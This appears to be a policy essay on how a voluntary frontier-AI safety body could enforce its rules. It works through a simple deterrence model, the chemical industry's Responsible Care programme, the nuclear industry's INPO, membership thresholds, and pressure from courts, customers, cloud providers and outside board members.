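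A safety body depends on a handful of American companies as a group more than on any one of them. It could lose one and still cover most of the leading models, if the others stayed. But it could not safely ignore developers whose models are a few months behind. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Zhipu AI, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack.

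### A threat that is hard to carry out

A forum without the leading developers can govern little of what it was set up to cover. Meta's refusal to sign the EU code and xAI's partial signature narrowed the code's reach, although the AI Act still applied to both companies. A purely voluntary body has no such law to bind companies outside it.

If a forum that depends on the leading companies expels one, it loses that company's fees, expertise and information, and its rules may no longer cover the most capable models. The company knows this and can take the threat of expulsion less seriously. The Frontier Model Forum's capability condition for membership adds to the problem, because the companies best qualified to join are also the ones whose expulsion would hurt the forum most.

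Expulsion can also harm the public. If the Forum expelled a developer and stopped warning it about new jailbreaks, millions of people would still be using that developer's model. That risk alone would make a body that takes safety seriously hesitate to expel a member. It would do better to withdraw privileges that don't affect safety, such as a vote or the use of a logo.

### The arithmetic of a threat

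A simple model shows how much this hesitation matters. Let c be what a company pays to comply, in delays, staff and lost sales. If it does not comply, the body detects the breach with probability p and then carries out the penalty with probability q, which costs the company L. A company that cares only about its own costs complies if

c < p × q × L.

As an invented example, suppose a company loses 10 by complying and 30 if it is expelled, and the chance of detection is 0.5. A small member believes the body would almost certainly expel it if it detected a breach, so q is 0.9. Its expected loss from a breach is 0.5 × 0.9 × 30 = 13.5, which is more than 10, so it complies. A leader believes the body would probably back down and puts q at 0.2. Its expected loss is 3, so it does not comply.

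| Case | p | q | L | Expected loss | Complies if c = 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small member | 0.5 | 0.9 | 30 | 13.5 | Yes |
| Leader | 0.5 | 0.2 | 30 | 3 | No |
| Leader, certain detection | 1 | 0.2 | 30 | 6 | No |
| Leader, automatic penalty | 0.5 | 0.9 | 30 | 13.5 | Yes |
| Leader, four times the loss | 0.5 | 0.2 | 120 | 12 | Yes |
| Leader, milder but near-certain penalty | 0.5 | 0.95 | 22 | 10.45 | Yes |

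Better detection alone does not change the leader's choice in this example. Even if evaluators caught every breach, the leader would expect to lose only 6, because it still doubts that the body would act. At the original level of detection, the body would have to raise q above two-thirds or L above 100. The last row may be the most useful to a real body, because a lighter penalty, such as a suspension or a fine, can deter more than expulsion if the body is willing to impose it.

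A voluntary body can penalize a company only so much, because the company can resign before it is expelled. It then loses only the value of membership and some reputation. If that loss is smaller than the burden of complying, the company has no reason to join, or it joins and ignores the rules. Very large penalties therefore have to come from outside the body.

False accusations also weaken deterrence. If the body wrongly accuses a compliant company with probability f, complying no longer rules out the penalty, and the condition becomes c < (p − f) × q × L. With f at 0.2, the small member gains only 0.3 × 0.9 × 30 = 8.1 by complying, which is less than c, so it stops complying. False accusations are a danger in AI because experts often disagree about what a test result means.

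The model leaves out reasons to comply that don't come from the body. Some executives and engineers fear what their models could do and would test them without any threat. Customers and recruits may avoid a company with a bad name, which raises L without a vote. But reputation is a limited incentive because the harm from a failure often falls on the whole industry, as Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*. A company that cuts corners then bears only part of the damage to the industry's reputation.

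It also assumes that a company can choose whether to comply. If a developer can't keep track of its own agents, a bigger penalty helps only if it leads to better monitoring.

### Responsible Care: an association that expelled nobody

The American chemical industry tried self-regulation with little threat of sanctions. Its trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created the Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, according to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000).

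The association had about 180 members, and all had to adopt the programme's six codes, which contained over 100 practices. The codes required companies to have certain procedures but not to achieve particular results. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could choose by how much, and King and Lenox note that using less office paper might have been enough. Companies assessed their own progress every year and sent in the findings, signed by the chief executive. The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had not expelled anyone for failing to meet the requirements. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was part of the reason the association had not expelled members, and it could also discourage the Frontier Model Forum from doing so.

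It was plausible that an industry association could improve its members' conduct without sanctions. Executives of lagging companies might feel ashamed in front of their peers, new norms might spread, and members could learn from each other how to pollute less. King and Lenox weighed these possibilities against the dangers that dirty companies might join to hide behind the association's good name (adverse selection) and that members might adopt the codes on paper without doing the work (moral hazard). Some companies could still have good reason to join. Du Pont, for example, was so large that it gained much of the benefit when the industry's reputation improved, even if smaller members did nothing.

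To test these ideas, the researchers compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) puts the sample at 1,500 companies. Members polluted more than non-members and were reducing their emissions more slowly, according to King's later account of the work, Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* This is consistent with both dangers, but it doesn't prove that joining made any company worse. Companies under the most pressure over their pollution may have been the most eager to join and also the slowest to clean up.

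In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to remove that bias. They followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001 and used instrumental variables, factors that affect whether a company joins but should not otherwise affect how much its plants pollute. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

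*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), by the same two researchers, found the opposite for accidents. It covered 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership cut accidents by about 69%, or roughly three a year for every 100 plants. A likely explanation is that managers had their own reasons to follow the safety code, because an explosion destroys company property and makes the news. Routine emissions do a company much less harm. If AI developers behave the same way, self-regulation will do more to prevent embarrassing escapes than to improve tests that no outsider sees.

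Studies of other voluntary programmes also disagree. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list some that found large reductions in pollution, others that found no effect and others that found harm. The evidence from Responsible Care supports a narrower conclusion, that members' willingness to sign up is a poor guide to whether they will improve.

#### What outside certification changed

After some initial resistance, the industry responded to the criticism by changing the programme's leadership, introducing outside verification and designing a system for disciplining and helping companies that fell short. Certification by an outside body became mandatory for all members in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. In the model's terms, certification raised p and the disciplinary system was meant to raise q.

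King believes the changes helped, citing 2005 research in which he and two colleagues found that members were more likely to have environmental management systems that were reducing toxic waste. But that research came out the year certification became mandatory, so it can hardly have measured the effect of the requirement. King also credits his own work with prompting the reforms, which gives him some interest in their success. And because the industry introduced verification and discipline together, even if there were a clear improvement, researchers could not tell which had caused it.

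The comparison with AI fails in two ways. Chemical companies had to report their toxic releases to the government, so researchers could compare members with non-members on one scale, but no law requires AI developers to report a common measure of danger. The chemical association also had far more members than any body for frontier AI could have, so it could have expelled a small offender without weakening itself much. It still expelled nobody, so fear of losing an indispensable member cannot be the only reason such bodies fail to act.

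### INPO: peer review with a regulator behind it

In 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, American nuclear operators founded a much stronger organization, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it.

A team of INPO staff and experienced people from other plants visits each site about every two years. They watch operators work, interview staff and look for weaknesses, and INPO then rates the plant. The company's chief executive receives the findings, and chief executives learn at private meetings how their plants compare. INPO does not publish the reports, which probably makes staff more candid but leaves the public unable to judge whether INPO is strict.

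Besides peer pressure, operators have financial reasons to take a bad rating seriously. They insure their plants with a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. Federal rules require operators to carry property insurance, so a company can't easily do without this coverage. Under the Price-Anderson Act, all operators must also contribute if an accident at one plant causes damage that exceeds the first layer of liability insurance, so each company could lose money if another runs its reactors carelessly.

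The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses every reactor and can shut one down. King and Lenox report that INPO twice disclosed its own assessment of a plant to the commission, which then inspected the plant and in one case ordered a shutdown. INPO prompted these actions by informing the commission, without having to expel or fine a member.

Two disclosures in about 20 years could mean that the threat worked or that INPO seldom dared to use it. INPO's effect on safety is also hard to measure because every operator joined, leaving no non-members for comparison. The government tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so some of the later improvement is due to those rules.

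AI companies could copy INPO's visits more easily than the conditions around them. When INPO began, most electricity companies had regional monopolies and lost little by telling each other about a fault, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers. A reactor also needs a licence to run and can't be moved, but an AI developer can train a model in another state or country. A US government worried about China may consider a leading developer harder to replace than one power station. Insurers would struggle too, since there are few past AI claims from which to calculate a premium and developers have no general duty to insure against severe harm from their models.

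### Waiting until enough leaders join

A company may refuse strict rules because it fears being the only one to follow them. Anthropic revised its safety policy based on this argument. An agreement can address this fear by taking effect only when enough companies have joined. Environmental treaties have used such thresholds. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer could take effect only after ratification by 11 countries that together consumed two-thirds of the chemicals it controlled.

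Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) identifies OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI, now called SpaceXAI, as the five largest AI developers. If an agreement started with these five and all had to sign before the rules took effect, each could block them or demand concessions for its signature. Requiring only four signatures would prevent a single refusal from blocking the rules. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change shows the danger of a high threshold. After the United States refused to ratify it, the treaty could not take effect without Russia, and it took effect only in 2005, more than seven years after countries adopted it.

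A membership threshold helps companies start together, but it does not stop one from cheating later and can even protect one that does. If four companies have joined and the rules lapse when membership falls below four, expelling a cheat would release the other three from the rules, which would discourage them from expelling it. The drafters could avoid this by applying the threshold only at the start, or by having a suspended member lose its vote but stay bound by the rules.

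### Penalties from courts, customers and chip owners

King writes in the Tuck School of Business article that the foremost need is for "a direct sanctioning mechanism". He adds that successful programmes often get their force from non-governmental organisations or the threat of regulation. For AI, the main outside sources of pressure could be the law, customers and the companies that own computing power.

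A legal penalty doesn't need competitors' votes, and a company can't avoid it by resigning from a forum. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover grows with the company, so L is larger for a leader. But governments can depend on leading developers too. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei arguing that a slowdown in democracies "will be limited by the lead that US companies have" over authoritarian countries. On that view, a government should not restrict its leading developers for longer than their lead lasts.

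Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough and got no clear answer. Chinese models have consistently trailed on the main index, yet Americans keep citing China's talent, electricity or data as reasons to fear losing. Qian argues that these advantages matter little in the short term because China lacks advanced chips and memory. If no lead ever feels safe, a government can always find a reason to spare its own companies from exclusion.

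Customers may be better placed than a forum to punish a leading developer. If a bank buys only from developers with a current safety certificate, a developer that loses its certificate also loses the bank's contract, with no vote needed. The bank can find a substitute because several companies' best models have similar capabilities. But changing supplier costs money, and it achieves nothing when all the leading developers have the same fault. Pressure from customers works worst against companies with few sales to lose. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. A sales ban also cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

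#### Computing power as a condition

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle control about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. A cloud company could write into its contracts that it will suspend capacity for training new models if an independent auditor finds a serious breach. Losing that capacity would hurt a developer that rents nearly all its hardware far more than expulsion from a forum would.

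Cloud companies have reasons not to cut off a suspended developer. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, so each would lose a large customer in which it owns a stake. Google and Meta would escape the penalty because they own their chips. A suspended developer might also find capacity elsewhere, since frontier developers do not use most of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. But OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, and replacing that much capacity would take time.

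Governments have already restricted access to computing power for other reasons, with some effect. The US Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and Zhipu AI reportedly delayed its releases because it had less access to advanced hardware, according to Tom's Hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025. This small share leaves them exposed to such rules. But companies that expect restrictions to last for years have both a reason and the time to find substitutes, and DeepSeek is moving to chips made by Huawei.

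The American restrictions also did not reward safe behaviour. To make developers more careful, a government would have to promise access to those that comply as well as deny it to those that don't. If a Chinese company would remain cut off however well it tested its models, the restriction gives it no reason to test them better.

### Votes for people who do not build models

When developers alone decide on penalties, each must consider that it could be next. Academics, insurers and representatives of the public do not have that worry. Suppose a board has six developers and five of these outsiders, and the accused developer cannot vote. Suspending it takes six of the remaining ten votes, so if all five outsiders agree, they have to persuade only one developer. If the board had only the six developers, three of the other five would have to vote against a competitor that may one day judge them.

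Outsiders need secure seats for this to work. The chemical industry abolished its Public Advisory Panel in 2000 and the panel's successor in 2006, according to a former member writing in *Environmental Ethics*. An AI body's founding rules could give outsiders votes that developers can't remove on their own. The body would also have to fund the outsiders without letting any one developer control the money.

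Giving outsiders votes does not fully solve the problem. They can be as reluctant as developers to lose a leading company, since its departure would weaken the body and make their own seats less important. They would also need independent evaluators to establish the facts before deciding on a penalty.

### Whether strict rules entrench the leaders

All of these remedies could give the leaders more power over their rivals. Higher compliance costs favor large companies. If an audit costs $10 million, a developer with revenue of $10 billion spends 0.1% of it, while one with revenue of $100 million spends 10%. Tying cloud access to membership would be worse, because the leaders could then deny a competitor the hardware it needs to catch up. The rules that look safest might leave the public permanently dependent on two or three companies that would be even harder to discipline.

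This objection is strong when members decide who may join and companies must be members to do business. It is weaker when duties apply to any model above a published level of danger, whoever made it. A small company with a harmless model would have no such duties. An independent body could certify non-members on the same terms as members, and a levy on large developers could pay for small companies' audits. Newcomers could appeal to someone outside the industry if a certifier turned them down.

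The cost of chips already shields the leading companies from competition far more than any current safety rule does, so a well-designed audit may add only modestly to that protection. It will add some, because a small developer whose model suddenly becomes dangerous would face new duties just as it became a serious competitor. But exempting that developer would be hard to defend when the GLM-5.3 attacks on Firefox show what a model months behind the frontier can already do.
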